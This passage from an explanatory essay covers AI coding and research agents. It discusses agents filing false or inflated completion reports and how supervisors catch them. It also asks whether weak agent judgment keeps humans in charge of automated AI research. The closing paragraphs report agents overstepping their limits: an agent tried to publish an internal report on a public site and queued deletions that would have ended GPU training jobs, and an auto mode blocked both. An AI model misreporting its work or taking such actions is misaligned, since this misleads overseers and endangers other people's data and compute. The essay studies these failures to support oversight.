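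People also need to check agents' completion reports, because agents often claim to have finished work that failed. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions that seriously mismatched the code. Some described changes the agent had never made. The mismatched pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge. Reviewers can catch some of them in seconds by looking for an empty set of changes, a description too short for the amount of code, or leftover template text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

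A supervisor can catch other false reports only by comparing the work with the plan. One agent in the study by Felder and colleagues passed every test for its feature but had stopped after the server code, skipping the planned changes to the website and mobile app. Waypoint has the agent attach evidence, such as a command and its output, to each item on a checklist. Across its 16 plans, agents marked 161 of the 210 items as complete with evidence and left the other 49 for a person to judge. Since the agent writes these records itself, a supervisor should rerun at least the most important checks.

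### Does weak judgment keep people in charge?

Some forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that agents will soon automate AI research. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as researchers handing whole projects to agents and judging whether the results advance their work. If agents cannot tell which ideas are promising or when a question has an adequate answer, researchers have to keep making those decisions. People would then remain in charge, and the time they need to decide would limit the pace of research.

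A simple calculation shows how strong this limit could be. Suppose human decisions take up a fifth of a research project, and agents do everything else ten times as fast as people. The project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) = 3.6.

If human decisions take up a fifth of a research project, even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times as fast. The limit may be lower, because faster experiments produce more results for people to interpret. It may also be higher, because the researchers Owen interviewed said that hypotheses and planning took relatively little of their time. If human decisions take up only a twentieth of a project, the maximum rises to twentyfold. In either case, weak judgment would slow automated research but still allow a large acceleration.

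Developers can also choose research that needs less judgment. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents outperformed human experts on automatically scored tasks, such as training small language models more efficiently. If enough progress comes from such work, agents could speed up AI research considerably even if they still write poor papers on open questions.

Agents' weak judgment may not last, because training on good choices has already improved some kinds of judgment. This makes weak judgment a poor basis for a long-term safety plan, though it doesn't show that agents will soon choose research goals as well as the best people do.

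People can be necessary to a project without controlling it. Lillich set the goals for Greenhouse, approved the plan and could have stopped the work at any time, yet the agent effectively decided what to build. A researcher who supplies ideas to hundreds of agents may know even less about what each one is doing.

Strong execution can also make poor judgment more dangerous, as it did when agents broke into real systems during the security tests. Besides the billing role case, Anthropic describes two others from its own offices. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A less capable agent might not have found the public site or written the deletion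 commands. Auto mode blocked the action in both cases.
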